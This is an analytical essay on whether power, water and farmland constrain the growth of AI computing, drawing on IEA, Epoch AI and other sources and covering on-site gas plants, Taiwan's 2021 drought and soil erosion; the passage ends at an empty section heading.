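| Memory for AI chips | Shortage until at least the end of 2027 | IEA |

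Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, which lengthened the wait for all buyers. Transformers, which adjust the voltage of the power before it reaches the computers, have been so hard to get that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own, one of its managers told The Information.

Nobody knows how much of the demand in the queues for grid connections is real. According to the IET, 140 proposed data centres in Britain would together need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. The IEA warns that not all projects will go ahead, and that developers often ask for larger connections than they need at first. Utilities risk building too much if they trust every application, or leaving real customers waiting if they trust too few.

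Some regions lack generating capacity. In 2025, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, could not buy enough future capacity to meet projected demand. The region is short of power stations rather than fuel, since the United States produces more gas than it uses. New power stations can fix the shortage, but probably not within the two years it takes to build a data centre.

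### Ways around the grid

Many developers no longer wait for a grid connection and generate their own power on site, usually from gas. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power because it doesn't pass through the meter between the site and the grid. xAI used this approach to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in only 122 days.

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for such sites, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis sells this data, and ordering equipment is only an early step towards a working plant. Only about 3 GW of US computing will run on such power by the end of 2026. The IEA is much more cautious and expects 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030. When it checked US projects by satellite, only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building.

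The figures differ partly because they count different things. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand, since AI servers can change their power draw by more than half their rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that reliable supply takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has over 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each, more than 2.1 GW in all, for 1.4 GW of computers, or about 50% more. Allowing for such spares, 75 GW of orders would serve 44 to 58 GW of demand, which is still about twice the IEA's upper figure. The IEA's estimate also predates most of the second-quarter orders, so it looks too low.

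An on-site power plant for 1 GW of computers costs about $5 billion. Spread over ten years without interest, that is nearly 6 cents per kilowatt-hour before fuel. US industry pays 7 to 8 cents in total for grid power. On-site power is therefore expensive, but it still costs far less than 93 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price at which owners would switch off chips they have already installed.

Permits can take longer than construction, so developers choose their state carefully. xAI's Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border, and its power plant is in Mississippi. That state let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit as "temporary" units, an exemption that opponents are challenging in federal court. In March 2026 it approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Oracle's Project Jupiter switched to fuel cells,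 which pollute less, after delays with its permits and gas pipeline.

A data centre can run on solar power without a gas pipeline, but it needs batteries to run through the night. A site that draws a constant 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, it needs 4 GW of them, plus batteries that hold about 16 gigawatt-hours. At $1 per watt for panels and $150 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, that comes to $6.4 billion, not much more than a gas plant and with no fuel to buy. This excludes the cost of land and of the generators or grid connection the site would still need for a run of cloudy days. Most technology companies instead sign contracts with solar and wind farms elsewhere on the grid. Technology companies accounted for about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA, but such contracts don't speed up a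 site's own grid connection.

Nuclear power will contribute later, if at all. At the end of 2024, data centre operators had conditional agreements to buy power from 25 GW of small modular reactors, and by April 2026 the total had risen to 45 GW. Manufacturers hope to build these newly designed reactors in factories, but the agreements do not guarantee that anyone will build them. The large reactors that the IEA expects to start up in 2027 are mainly in China and India.

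The cheapest option may be for data centres to use less power for a few hours a year. Utilities size a grid for its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity at other times. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid could take on another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, which is equivalent to a full shutdown for 22 hours. Texas already requires something similar in some cases. In May 2026 its regulator approved a direct supply from a 1,099-megawatt gas plant to a 760-megawatt data centre in Freestone County. When the grid operator calls, the data centre has 30 minutes to reduce its use or switch to backup power, and the plant must send its full output to the grid. The lost computing would cost owners very little, but they have been slow to offer such cuts because reducing the power of a large training run at short notice is technically hard. Batteries would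 help, and the IEA thinks data centres could install 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

### Can AI companies pay their way past the problem?

CSIS assumes that electricity is the tightest limit on US computing. Anthropic warned in July 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. US electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for the previous two decades. Epoch AI's research that year found that companies could probably get the chips and money for the leading supercomputer of 2030, but perhaps not the 9 GW of power it would need (PYMNTS, *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*).

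By December 2025, Epoch AI was arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. This is consistent with the earlier finding, which concerned a single machine. The largest US power station has a capacity of about 7 GW, so supplying 9 GW to one place would be very hard. But companies can spread a training run over several sites linked by fibre-optic cable, and Epoch AI has worked out how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites.

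The main argument for optimism is that electricity is a small share of the cost of computing. In Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Josh You reports that powering an H100 costs about $1,000 a year, while renting one costs over $15,000.

Holbrook and colleagues claim that 1 GW of computing can bring in $100 billion a year from customers, so an AI company could pay for a $5 billion power plant in 20 days. That is a best case. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic had an estimated 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and its revenue was running at $30 billion a year three months later. That is at most $21 billion per gigawatt, because its capacity had grown in the meantime. Some of that capacity trains models instead of serving customers. Even at $21 billion a year, a gigawatt would bring in enough revenue to pay for the plant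 in about three months, so the argument still holds.

Until manufacturers make more turbines, developers who bid against each other for them only raise the price. But high prices have brought in new suppliers. Holbrook and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres in 2025 and 22 a year later, many of them makers of piston engines rather than turbines.

Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) treats usable computing as limited by the smaller of two quantities, the power available and the power that the available chips could use. It describes the United States as short of power and China as short of chips. The claim about China is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

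Prices give a rough test of whether power is scarcer than chips in the United States. If it were much scarcer, unpowered chips would pile up and manufacturers would cut prices, even while the rent for working chips rose. Rents did rise by about 30% in early 2026, but Nvidia still earned gross margins of 70% to 75%, and memory for AI chips was in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that customers had received about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and had perhaps 16 million running, which is what a normal installation time of three months would produce. If the real delay was six months, only 12 million were running, and power may explain part of the longer delay. On balance, chips and power seem about equally scarce, so ending the power shortage alone would not speed up the growth of computing very much.

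### The energy shock of 2026

The closest thing so far to a real test of how an energy crisis affects computing began at the end of February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. The world temporarily lost nearly 20% of its liquefied natural gas supply, and by April gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. In the second quarter, wholesale electricity in the European Union and Japan cost over 30% more than a year earlier.

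In April, Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* described chip shortages and lower investment as increasingly possible. Mr You expected little damage. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips, used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. This cost about $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue. He estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip factories. Helium, which the factories use to cool silicon wafers, was more worrying because the Gulf supplies about a third of it, but he expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers. He was more concerned about planned data centres in Europe and Asia, and about investment from the Gulf states, whose oil income had collapsed.

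Spending on computing kept growing. World computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's November figures. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and its spending was growing fourfold a year. The total computing power of Google's AI chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters. World electricity demand also kept rising, and the IEA forecast faster growth for 2026 than for 2025. The countries that did cut back were poor gas importers such as Bangladesh and Pakistan, as the economics of cost shares would predict.

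The test was milder for computing than for the rest of the world, though. Wholesale power prices hardly changed in the United States, where most AI data centres are. US gas exporters were already shipping as much as their terminals could handle, so foreign buyers could not draw more gas out of the country by offering higher prices. Companies may also have moved projects from Europe and Asia to America, which would not show up in total spending. The crisis may not be over, and according to the IEA's *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (November 2026), the scale of its effects depends on how long it lasts.

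Iranian attacks also disrupted Amazon's cloud services in the Gulf, and Iran threatened to destroy the gigawatt-scale site that OpenAI's partners were building in the United Arab Emirates. The Information pointed to a slower danger, that expensive oil could raise inflation and interest rates and make it harder to borrow for new data centres. That would be a form of Reitan's indirect limit, since the shortage would affect computing through the capital market.

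### How much growth will the power allow?

If AI data centres triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, that use grows by about 25% a year. Energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year, so installed compute could grow by a factor of 1.25 × 1.4 ≈ 1.75 a year. It would then grow about 16-fold in five years, compared with about 390-fold if it kept growing at its average rate since 2022, 3.3-fold a year.

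To grow 3.3-fold a year on the IEA's projected power, computing would need chips that became 2.6 times as efficient every year. None of the periods compared earlier had a gain above 55%. Slower growth in computing, or more power than the IEA projects, is more likely than efficiency gains that large.

The IEA's projection is more likely to be wrong. By its own figures, AI data centres grew by 50% in 2025, twice the average it expects from now on, and the on-site orders suggest that developers have found more power than it assumed. Other forecasts have already risen. In 2025, Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expected US AI capacity to pass 50 GW by 2030, according to a summary of their report in Modern Power Systems. In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote that it could reach 100 GW if the trend continued. For comparison, US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

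Yet even 100 GW would not sustain the present pace. If 20 of the 30 GW at the end of 2025 were in the United States, reaching 100 GW in five years takes growth of 38% a year. The table shows what each rate of power growth would allow if efficiency kept improving by 40%:

| Growth of AI power per year | Growth of installed compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold | 25 months |
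| 25% (IEA projection) | 1.75-fold | 15 months |
| 38% (100 GW in the United States by 2030) | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| 80% (chip sales since 2024) | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

Growth therefore seems likely to slow to between 1.75- and 2-fold a year by 2030. That would still be exponential, and faster than the doubling every two years in Moore's law.

A shortage of capital may slow the growth of computing before a shortage of power does. The large cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year, and total spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Five more years of 70% growth would take that spending to $14 trillion a year. Epoch AI expected the investment of five of the largest companies to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings.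 It did not think financing would be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI companies, but the IEA warns that the growth of data centres now depends on investor sentiment in the capital markets.

How much electricity AI needs depends on customer demand. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) estimates the electricity behind OpenAI's paid services from the company's accounts. Serving customers cost about $8 billion. If a quarter of that went on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the company used 20 TWh, about as much as two large power stations produce. The true figure may be well below that, because electricity is a small share of other AI costs and a quarter is probably too high. *AI Electricity use* concludes that present use needs little power, and that only the growth implied by AI companies' valuations would need a huge amount. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*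 (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so customers had not yet lost interest. If they do, there will be more generators than data centres can use. A small second-hand market for turbines already exists, because developers whose projects failed are selling the ones they had ordered.

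## How much water does computing need, and who goes short in a drought?

Most power plants, many data centres and all chip factories need water, so computing could run short of it even where power is plentiful. Published figures often mix two measures. Water withdrawal is all the water taken from a source, and water consumption is the part that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates. A power plant that pumps river water through its condensers and returns it slightly warmer withdraws a lot of water but consumes little. A US gallon is 3.8 litres, and a tonne of water is 264 gallons.

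### Cooling, electricity and chips

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which leaves a data centre in two stages. First, air or a closed loop of liquid carries it away from the chips without using up any water. The building then releases the heat outside, often through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that released all its heat this way would consume about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour.

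Most sites consume less. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, give 2024 figures of 0.10 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour for five large technology companies. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, cite an estimate of 1.8 litres for AI data centres, but this is more than evaporation requires and looks too high for an average. They also found that a typical data centre consumes 74% of the water it withdraws. The average for US public water supplies is about 12%, because most household water goes down the drain and back to a river.

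Power plants need water to condense steam. With cooling towers, gas plants consume 0.5 to 1.9 litres per kilowatt-hour and coal plants 2 to 3.9, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026). *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that wind turbines and solar panels consume almost none.

Chip factories rinse silicon wafers with ultrapure water because even tiny contaminants can damage a transistor. The chipmaker TSMC withdrew 83 million tonnes of water in 2021 and discharged 55 million as wastewater, so it consumed about a third. In 2022 its withdrawals rose to 105 million tonnes, about as much as all US data centres withdrew for cooling in 2024. TSMC used 14.3% more water per wafer layer in 2024 than in 2010, which it attributes partly to factories running below capacity.

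### How much water is that in total?

The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers*, published in July 2026, compiles the main US estimates. US data centres directly consume 17 to 19 billion gallons of water a year, which could rise to 60 to 110 billion by 2030. Generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons in 2023.

The figure of 211 billion gallons comes from the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which puts direct consumption in 2023 at 17.4 billion. The 19 billion probably comes from Han and colleagues' lowest estimate for 2024, a withdrawal of 68 million gallons a day. About 77% of that evaporates, which comes to roughly 19 billion gallons a year. Their highest estimate gives 22 billion.

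The projection for 2030 is also from Han and colleagues. It assumes that the electricity used by computers in large data centres grows by 21% to 32% a year, and that water use per kilowatt-hour stays at its 2024 level. If water use per kilowatt-hour fell by 10% a year instead, water consumption in 2030 would be about half the projected amount.

The estimate of 211 billion gallons needs more caution because it works out at over 4 litres per kilowatt-hour, more than even coal plants consume. Much of it is probably evaporation from the reservoirs of hydroelectric dams, which would happen with or without data centres. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) adds that the estimate leaves out on-site power plants and companies' contracts with wind and solar farms. If gas plants with cooling towers had generated all 192 TWh that US data centres used in 2024, they would have consumed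 only 25 to 96 billion gallons of water.

| Billion gallons a year | Withdrawal | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| US data centres, cooling, 2024 | 25–29 | 19–22 |
| US data centres, cooling, 2030 (no water savings) | 80–150 | 60–110 |
| Electricity for US data centres, 2023 | – | 211 |
| TSMC, 2021 | 22 | 7 |
| US public water systems | 12,900 | 1,540 |
| US crop irrigation | 38,000 | – |

Cooling data centres takes about 0.03% of all the water withdrawn in the United States. By ITIF's figures, running data centres and generating their electricity together account for less than 1% of national water consumption, and cooling alone accounts for less than 0.08%. If American farmers cut irrigation by 1%, they would save about 14 times as much water as data centres withdraw for cooling.

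US data centres used about 46% of the electricity consumed by data centres worldwide in 2024. If data centres elsewhere need as much water per kilowatt-hour, the world's data centres withdrew 54 to 62 billion gallons for cooling, or a little over 0.2 cubic kilometres. This estimate is rough because climates and cooling systems differ. But the world withdraws about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, and farming takes about 70% of that, which is more than 10,000 times the estimate for cooling data centres.

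### Why a small share can be too much for one town

A town cannot use another region's spare water, because water is heavy and there is no national network of pipes. The Water Foundation reports that two-thirds of US data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress, and that municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water. Power plants can add to the strain. In seven states with about half of the country's data centres, 66% of the electricity generated depends on water from stressed areas, according to an estimate by the nonprofit Ceres reported in Facilities Dive.

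Utilities have to build pipes and treatment plants to meet demand on the hottest day of the year, when data centres need the most water. Han and colleagues estimate that a data centre's peak daily use is typically 3 to 10 times its average. The most extreme case is a planned site in Wisconsin. It needs an average of 23,000 gallons a day, but its request is for 700,000 because it will use water cooling for at most 480 hours a year. Cooling systems that evaporate water only in hot weather reduce annual water use but make the peak steeper.

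A 100-megawatt data centre with evaporative cooling needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water a day at peak. In the latest national survey, from 2006, the average US water system had 0.72 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. In Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water" in response to a new data centre's request for 6 million gallons a day.

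Han and colleagues describe a large technology company that is building a data centre in a new industrial district in Indiana. The company has secured 8 million gallons of water a day and 4 million gallons a day of wastewater capacity. The planned peak is at least 6.3 times the average, so average use would be at most 1.3 million gallons a day. To supply the district, the local water project is adding 25 million gallons a day, of which the data centre will get 32%. The new supply costs $560 million, and upgrades to existing pipes and wastewater plants cost another $575 million. The work takes about six years, so the data centre may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031.

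### Using electricity instead of water

A data centre can avoid evaporation by blowing outside air over sealed radiators, much as a car does. This dry cooling needs no water, but it takes more electricity, especially on hot days. Technology companies say evaporative cooling uses 25% to 35% less electricity than dry cooling at the summer peak. The difference over a whole year is smaller. In Nevada, a data centre that relies mainly on dry cooling used 6% to 10% more electricity for the same computing load than an evaporatively cooled one owned by the same company.

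Companies often describe their sites as "closed-loop", which can be misleading. The liquid that cools the chips recirculates, but the building may still evaporate other water to cool that liquid. The Indiana data centre has a closed loop and still needs its 8 million gallons on the hottest days. The site described in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) also has a closed loop but uses no evaporative cooling, so all of its water consumption is at power plants.

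Dry cooling needs more electricity, which moves some water consumption to power plants. At the US average of about 4 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating the extra electricity in the Nevada example would consume 0.3 to 0.5 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers. Full evaporative cooling would consume about 1.5 litres on site. So dry cooling saves water overall even with the highest estimate for the grid, and it saves more if the electricity comes from wind or solar farms.

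*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes how a water shortage can cause a power shortage. Data centres without enough water switch to less energy-efficient cooling, which leaves less power for computing. Newer AI hardware reduces this problem because liquid-cooled chips can run with warmer coolant, which outside air can cool for more of the year.

### Taiwan's drought of 2021

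Taiwan gets much of its water from summer typhoons. In 2020, for the first time since 1964, none made landfall, and by May 2021 reservoirs had fallen below 20% of capacity. Farms, homes and TSMC's factories were all short of water, and the government had to choose which users to protect.

Taiwan's farmers lost their water first. *Taiwan Drought Results in Rice Area Reduction and Crop Loss* (Lin and Syngle, 2021), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, describes two rounds of cuts. In October 2020 the government stopped irrigating 19,000 hectares, mostly planted with rice that was already forming ears, and offered rice growers NT$140,000 (about $5,000) per hectare. For the first rice crop of 2021, it stopped irrigating all 74,000 hectares that drew on reservoirs. That was nearly a quarter of Taiwan's irrigated farmland and 46% of the area planted with the same crop a year earlier.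 Farmers received NT$82,000 to NT$93,000 (about $3,000 to $3,400) per hectare, over NT$7 billion (about $250 million) in total.

The government restricted households next, cutting off water for two days a week in Taichung and neighbouring Miaoli County from 6 April. The South China Morning Post put the number of people affected at 1.06 million. Two science parks in Taichung, where TSMC and the American memory maker Micron have factories, kept their supply but had to use 15% less water. The government planned to raise the cut to 17% in June if no rain came, according to Reuters' *Drought-hit Taiwan plans more water curbs for chip hubs* (2021).

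TSMC made up for the cuts by recycling more water and bringing in more by road. Barrett (2021), in *Taiwan's drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use*, reports that the company was already recycling about 87% of the water from its manufacturing processes in 2019 and aimed to use each drop about 3.5 times. It reportedly had 200 tanker trucks ready. Wccftech's *TSMC Using Water Tankers For Chip Production As 5nm Plant Faces Rationing* gives a price of $1,000 for a 20-tonne load, or $50 a tonne. That is very expensive for water, but TSMC's revenue in 2021 was about $690 for every tonne it withdrew, so buying all its water at the tanker price would have cost about 7% of its revenue.

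The drought did not hurt chip production. TSMC says its factories ran as usual throughout. It shipped 14.2 million wafers in 2021, its revenue rose 18.5%, and its Taiwanese factories took 8% more city water than in 2020. The value of all chips made in Taiwan rose 22.4%, according to SMM's *Output of Semiconductors in Taiwan, China reached 4.08 trillion TWD in 2021* (2022). Higher chip prices account for some of that growth, but none of these figures suggests a loss from the drought.

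Farming uses 72% of Taiwan's water, and industry as a whole uses 9%. TSMC's factories took less than 0.5% of the total, although in Hsinchu they used over 10% of the supply from two local reservoirs. Taiwan's reservoirs normally provide about 1.1 billion tonnes of irrigation water a year, 15 times what TSMC takes from city supplies there. TSMC could therefore have used only a small part of the water that farmers gave up, leaving the rest for homes and other industries.

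The result fits the economics of cost shares, but the government, not the market, made the choice. Water prices in Taiwan are low, and officials hesitate to raise them because poor households would suffer. The government paid the NT$7 billion in compensation, but TSMC could easily have outbid the farmers, since that sum was only 0.4% of its revenue. In a New York Times report carried by The Japan Times (2021), an official of the Water Resources Agency said that harvests would have been poor even with irrigation, so sending water to farms instead of homes and factories would have been "lose-lose". One rice grower, Chuang Cheng-deng, feared that his customers would switch to other suppliers for good, a loss that one season's compensation doesn't cover.

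Taiwan could manage without part of a harvest because it had enough rice in storage for seven and a half months. A government facing a food shortage might have decided differently. The policy lasted beyond the emergency. Michigan Public (2023) reported that rice farmers in southern Taiwan were unable to plant for the third year in a row and received subsidies instead.

A planned data centre has a weaker claim to water than an existing chip factory. If TSMC had stopped production, Taiwan would have lost exports and jobs immediately. A county that turns down a data centre loses only future tax revenue, and the developer can build elsewhere. Thames Water, Britain's largest water company, has discussed restricting data centres' water use during the hottest periods. In the United States, local opposition, often over water, has stopped some projects.

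### Does water limit growth, or only its location and cost?

Water is cheap compared with the revenue from computing. If a 1-gigawatt data centre removed all its heat by evaporation, it would withdraw about 18 million tonnes of water a year. Recycled or desalinated water at $1 a tonne, a fairly high price for a large modern desalination plant, would cost it $18 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of the $21 billion a year it can earn, by the lower of the earlier estimates. Even at Taiwan's tanker price, the water would cost only about 4% of revenue.

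Pipes and treatment plants cost more, but the amount is still small compared with the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies spend on AI infrastructure. Han and colleagues value the new water capacity that US data centres will need between 2024 and 2030 at $7 billion to $58 billion, if the centres keep using as much water per kilowatt-hour as in 2024. Time is the greater problem, because finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years or more.

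*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) treats water use as a hard limit on where and how companies can deploy AI. That is reasonable for a particular town, but developers can avoid the limit by using dry cooling. If every data centre relied on evaporative cooling and had to switch to dry cooling, each would have to run 25% to 35% fewer computers, assuming a fixed power supply that has to cover the hottest day. If installed compute grew 1.75-fold a year, the industry would make up the loss in six to nine months. The real loss would be smaller, because many sites already use little or no water.

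Han and colleagues also cite a forecast that within five years water will matter more than power when companies choose sites. This could happen in dry regions, but it seems unlikely overall, because data centres need electricity and can do without evaporative cooling. Water therefore mainly affects where companies build data centres and how much power they need for cooling.

Chip factories are more vulnerable because they have no substitute for water when rinsing wafers. So many of the most advanced ones are in Taiwan that a drought severe enough to stop them would hold back computing everywhere. TSMC estimated in 2021 that a drought every ten years could reduce its annual revenue by an average of 0.7% to 1.1%, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Taiwan is making its factories less dependent on rain. Its Water Resources Agency lists 19 approved plants that will turn wastewater, mostly from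 households, into 628,100 tonnes of usable water a day, more than twice TSMC's average daily use worldwide in 2022.

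## Would the loss of soil and farmland slow computing?

Soil is the clearest test of Reitan's indirect argument because computing uses hardly any of it. Soil loss could slow computing only by drawing workers, energy and money into farming.

### How much land does computing take?

Nobody tracks the total area of American data centres. The blogger Andy Masley made a rough estimate from their capacity and the size of recent sites. He put the total at 600,000 to 1 million acres by 2030 (an acre is 0.4 hectares), with a central figure of about 900,000. The buildings would cover about 16,000 acres of that, and the rest would be the land around them.

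USDA's *Farms and Land in Farms 2025 Summary* (2026) counts 874 million acres of land in farms. Data centres would take up only 0.1% of that area even if they all stood on former farmland. Other causes remove far more. Farm Policy News (2026) gives a 2018 total of 899 million acres, so the country has been losing about 3.6 million acres a year. At that rate, it loses an area equal to the estimated area of all data centres every three months. Munch's *Ground Shift* finds that land under houses, roads and other development has grown by nearly 48 million acres since 1982. Masley counts another 30 million acres used to grow corn for ethanol, a petrol additive.

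Masley expects new power plants for US data centres to take 50 to 1,000 square miles, mostly depending on how much of the power is solar. For the whole world, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release from the UN's information service, reports an estimate of 14,500 square kilometres (1.45 million hectares) for the electricity that data centres will use in 2030, including supply chains. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) puts the world's agricultural land at nearly 4.8 billion hectares, about a third of it cropland, so the footprint equals 0.03% of agricultural land or 0.09% of cropland. Cropland grew by 78 million hectares between 2001 and 2023, according to Down To Earth's *India among countries with highest yield loss due to human-induced land degradation*. At that pace, it expands by the area of the data centre footprint about every five months. The footprint would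 be much larger only if the power came from crops, since the UN study finds that bioenergy takes about 100 times as much land as coal.

Land is also a tiny part of the cost of computing. New sites take about 1,500 to 3,000 acres per gigawatt. *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) reports that developers offered a Pennsylvania farmer $60,000 an acre. At that price, 3,000 acres would cost $180 million, less than 1% of what a gigawatt can earn in a year by the lower estimate above. An acre of corn brings in less than $1,000 a year before costs, so no farmer can outbid a data centre.

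### Disputes over farmland

The farmer in Pennsylvania, Mervin Raudabaugh, refused. He sold the development rights to his 261 acres to a conservation trust for less than $2 million, which permanently keeps the land as farmland.

Such conflicts are becoming more common because data centres are moving to the countryside. *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 87% of existing US data centres are in urban areas, but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. Residents of Prince William County, Virginia, have fought a plan to rezone 2,100 rural acres for data centres, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*.

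The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Cheyenne Buerger grew crops on 600 rented acres near Haskell until his landlord sold them for a Google data centre. He had 60 days to harvest his crop and leave. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, complains that developers are building on "our most valuable, most fertile farmland". Three major Texas projects will together use at least 16,000 acres. Texas lost over 100 times that area, 1.8 million acres of farmland, to other uses between 2017 and 2022.

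Masley thinks the country has far more farmland than it needs, and that a farmer who sells a field for ten times its agricultural value harms nobody. He also argues that higher land prices make the neighbours richer. His argument is convincing about the food supply, but it overlooks tenants. Landowners rented out 348 million acres in 2024, about two fifths of all US farmland, according to Munch. When a landlord sells, a tenant like Buerger loses the land and gets none of the money, and higher prices make it harder for him to buy other land.

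*Data Centers* (2026) argues that hospitals, warehouses and universities in Brazil also occupy land, so critics would have to show that data centres do more damage than comparable buildings. The damage depends on whether a site was already industrial or has native vegetation that builders would clear. The loss of farmland is therefore a weak objection to data centres in general, but it can be a strong one to a particular site.

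Local opposition can delay construction even where the loss of food would be negligible. County commissioners in Montour County, Pennsylvania, unanimously refused to rezone 800 acres, according to the campaign group Food and Water Watch in *The AI Data Center Boom Is Coming for Farmers* (2026). Residents of Conneaut, Ohio, are gathering signatures for a vote on a moratorium, Cooley reports in *Is a data center coming to Conneaut, Ohio?* (2026). Politics affected at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). Farmland is only one reason for the opposition. In the survey by White and colleagues, Americans rated their worry about data centres on farmland at 4.6 out of 7, below water (4.8) and electricity costs (5.2). A blocked project may also go elsewhere, as a former farm bureau chief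 argues in Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land*.

### How fast is soil disappearing?

Topsoil, the upper 30 centimetres or so, stores most of the water and nutrients that crops use. If D is its depth, E the depth lost to erosion each year and F the depth that forms each year, the soil lasts

D / (E − F) years,

provided that erosion is faster than formation. Otherwise it gets thicker.

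Daniel Evans and colleagues used this approach in a peer-reviewed study in 2020, which Our World in Data's *Do we only have 60 harvests left?* (2021) summarises. They collected 4,285 measurements of erosion from 255 places in 38 countries:

| How the land was managed | Soils with under 100 years left |
|---|---|
| Kept bare of plants | 34% |
| Farmed conventionally | 16% |
| Managed to conserve soil | 7% |

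About 7% of conventionally farmed soils were getting thicker. Among those that were thinning, the median lifespan was 491 years. Researchers chose which plots to measure rather than sampling the world's fields at random, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the area at risk. The remedies are well known and cheap. All the plots where farmers sowed a cover crop between harvests had at least a century of soil left. Ploughing across slopes instead of up and down them reduced the share of short-lived soils from 37% to 7%.

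These results contradict the popular claim that the world has only 60 harvests left. The claim goes back to a World Soil Day forum in December 2014, where Maria-Helena Semedo, a senior FAO official, said that all the world's topsoil could be gone within 60 years. Arsenault reported the remark in *Only 60 Years of Farming Left If Soil Degradation Continues*, and newspapers have repeated it since. Nobody has found a calculation behind it. A related figure of 100 harvests is usually credited to a study of allotments in Leicester, England, but the study does not contain that figure.

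Soil 30 centimetres deep would have to thin by 5 millimetres a year to vanish in 60 years. The median rate for thinning soils in Evans's data is 0.6 millimetres a year. More than 90% of conventionally farmed soils had over 60 years left, and erosion rates differ so widely that no single date could apply to all of them. But Semedo was right that soil forms very slowly. At the rate she gave, 3 centimetres in 1,000 years, 30 centimetres of lost topsoil would take 10,000 years to return. Jess Davies, one of Evans's co-authors, says in Lancaster University's *Global study reveals time running out for many soils* that losing even 16% of soils within a human lifetime would be too much.

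### Lower yields on some land, higher yields overall

Soil can lose much of its value long before it washes away, by losing organic matter or its ability to hold water. Semedo said that about a third of the world's soil was already degraded, which on agricultural land would mean 1.6 billion hectares. A newer FAO study compares soils today with their estimated condition without human activity. UN News' *FAO warns of ‘silent crisis’ as land degradation threatens billions* (2025) reports the study's finding that 1.7 billion people live where human-caused degradation has reduced crop yields by 10%. In a policy brief on the same findings, FAO (2025) calculates that reversing a tenth of the degradation on cropland could feed another 154 million people a year.

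Total production has nevertheless kept rising. Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable* reports that it tripled between 1964 and 2023, an average increase of 1.9% a year, mostly because farmers got more out of existing land. They had to, because cropland per person fell from about 0.24 hectares in 2001 to 0.19 in 2023. Growth of 1.9% a year would make up for a 10% loss of yield in less than six years. FAO expects the world to need 50% more farm output in 2050 than in 2012, which requires growth of only 1.1% a year.

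Past growth came partly from methods that cannot continue indefinitely. The irrigated area more than doubled, in some places by draining aquifers. According to the FAO brief, degradation reduces yields most in countries with a long history of intensive farming, but heavy use of synthetic fertiliser often masks the loss. Good harvests there depend on a steady supply of fertiliser as well as on the soil. US corn yields have risen linearly, by 1.9 bushels per acre each year, so the percentage gain shrinks as yields rise and is now about 1% a year.

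### From poor soil to less computing

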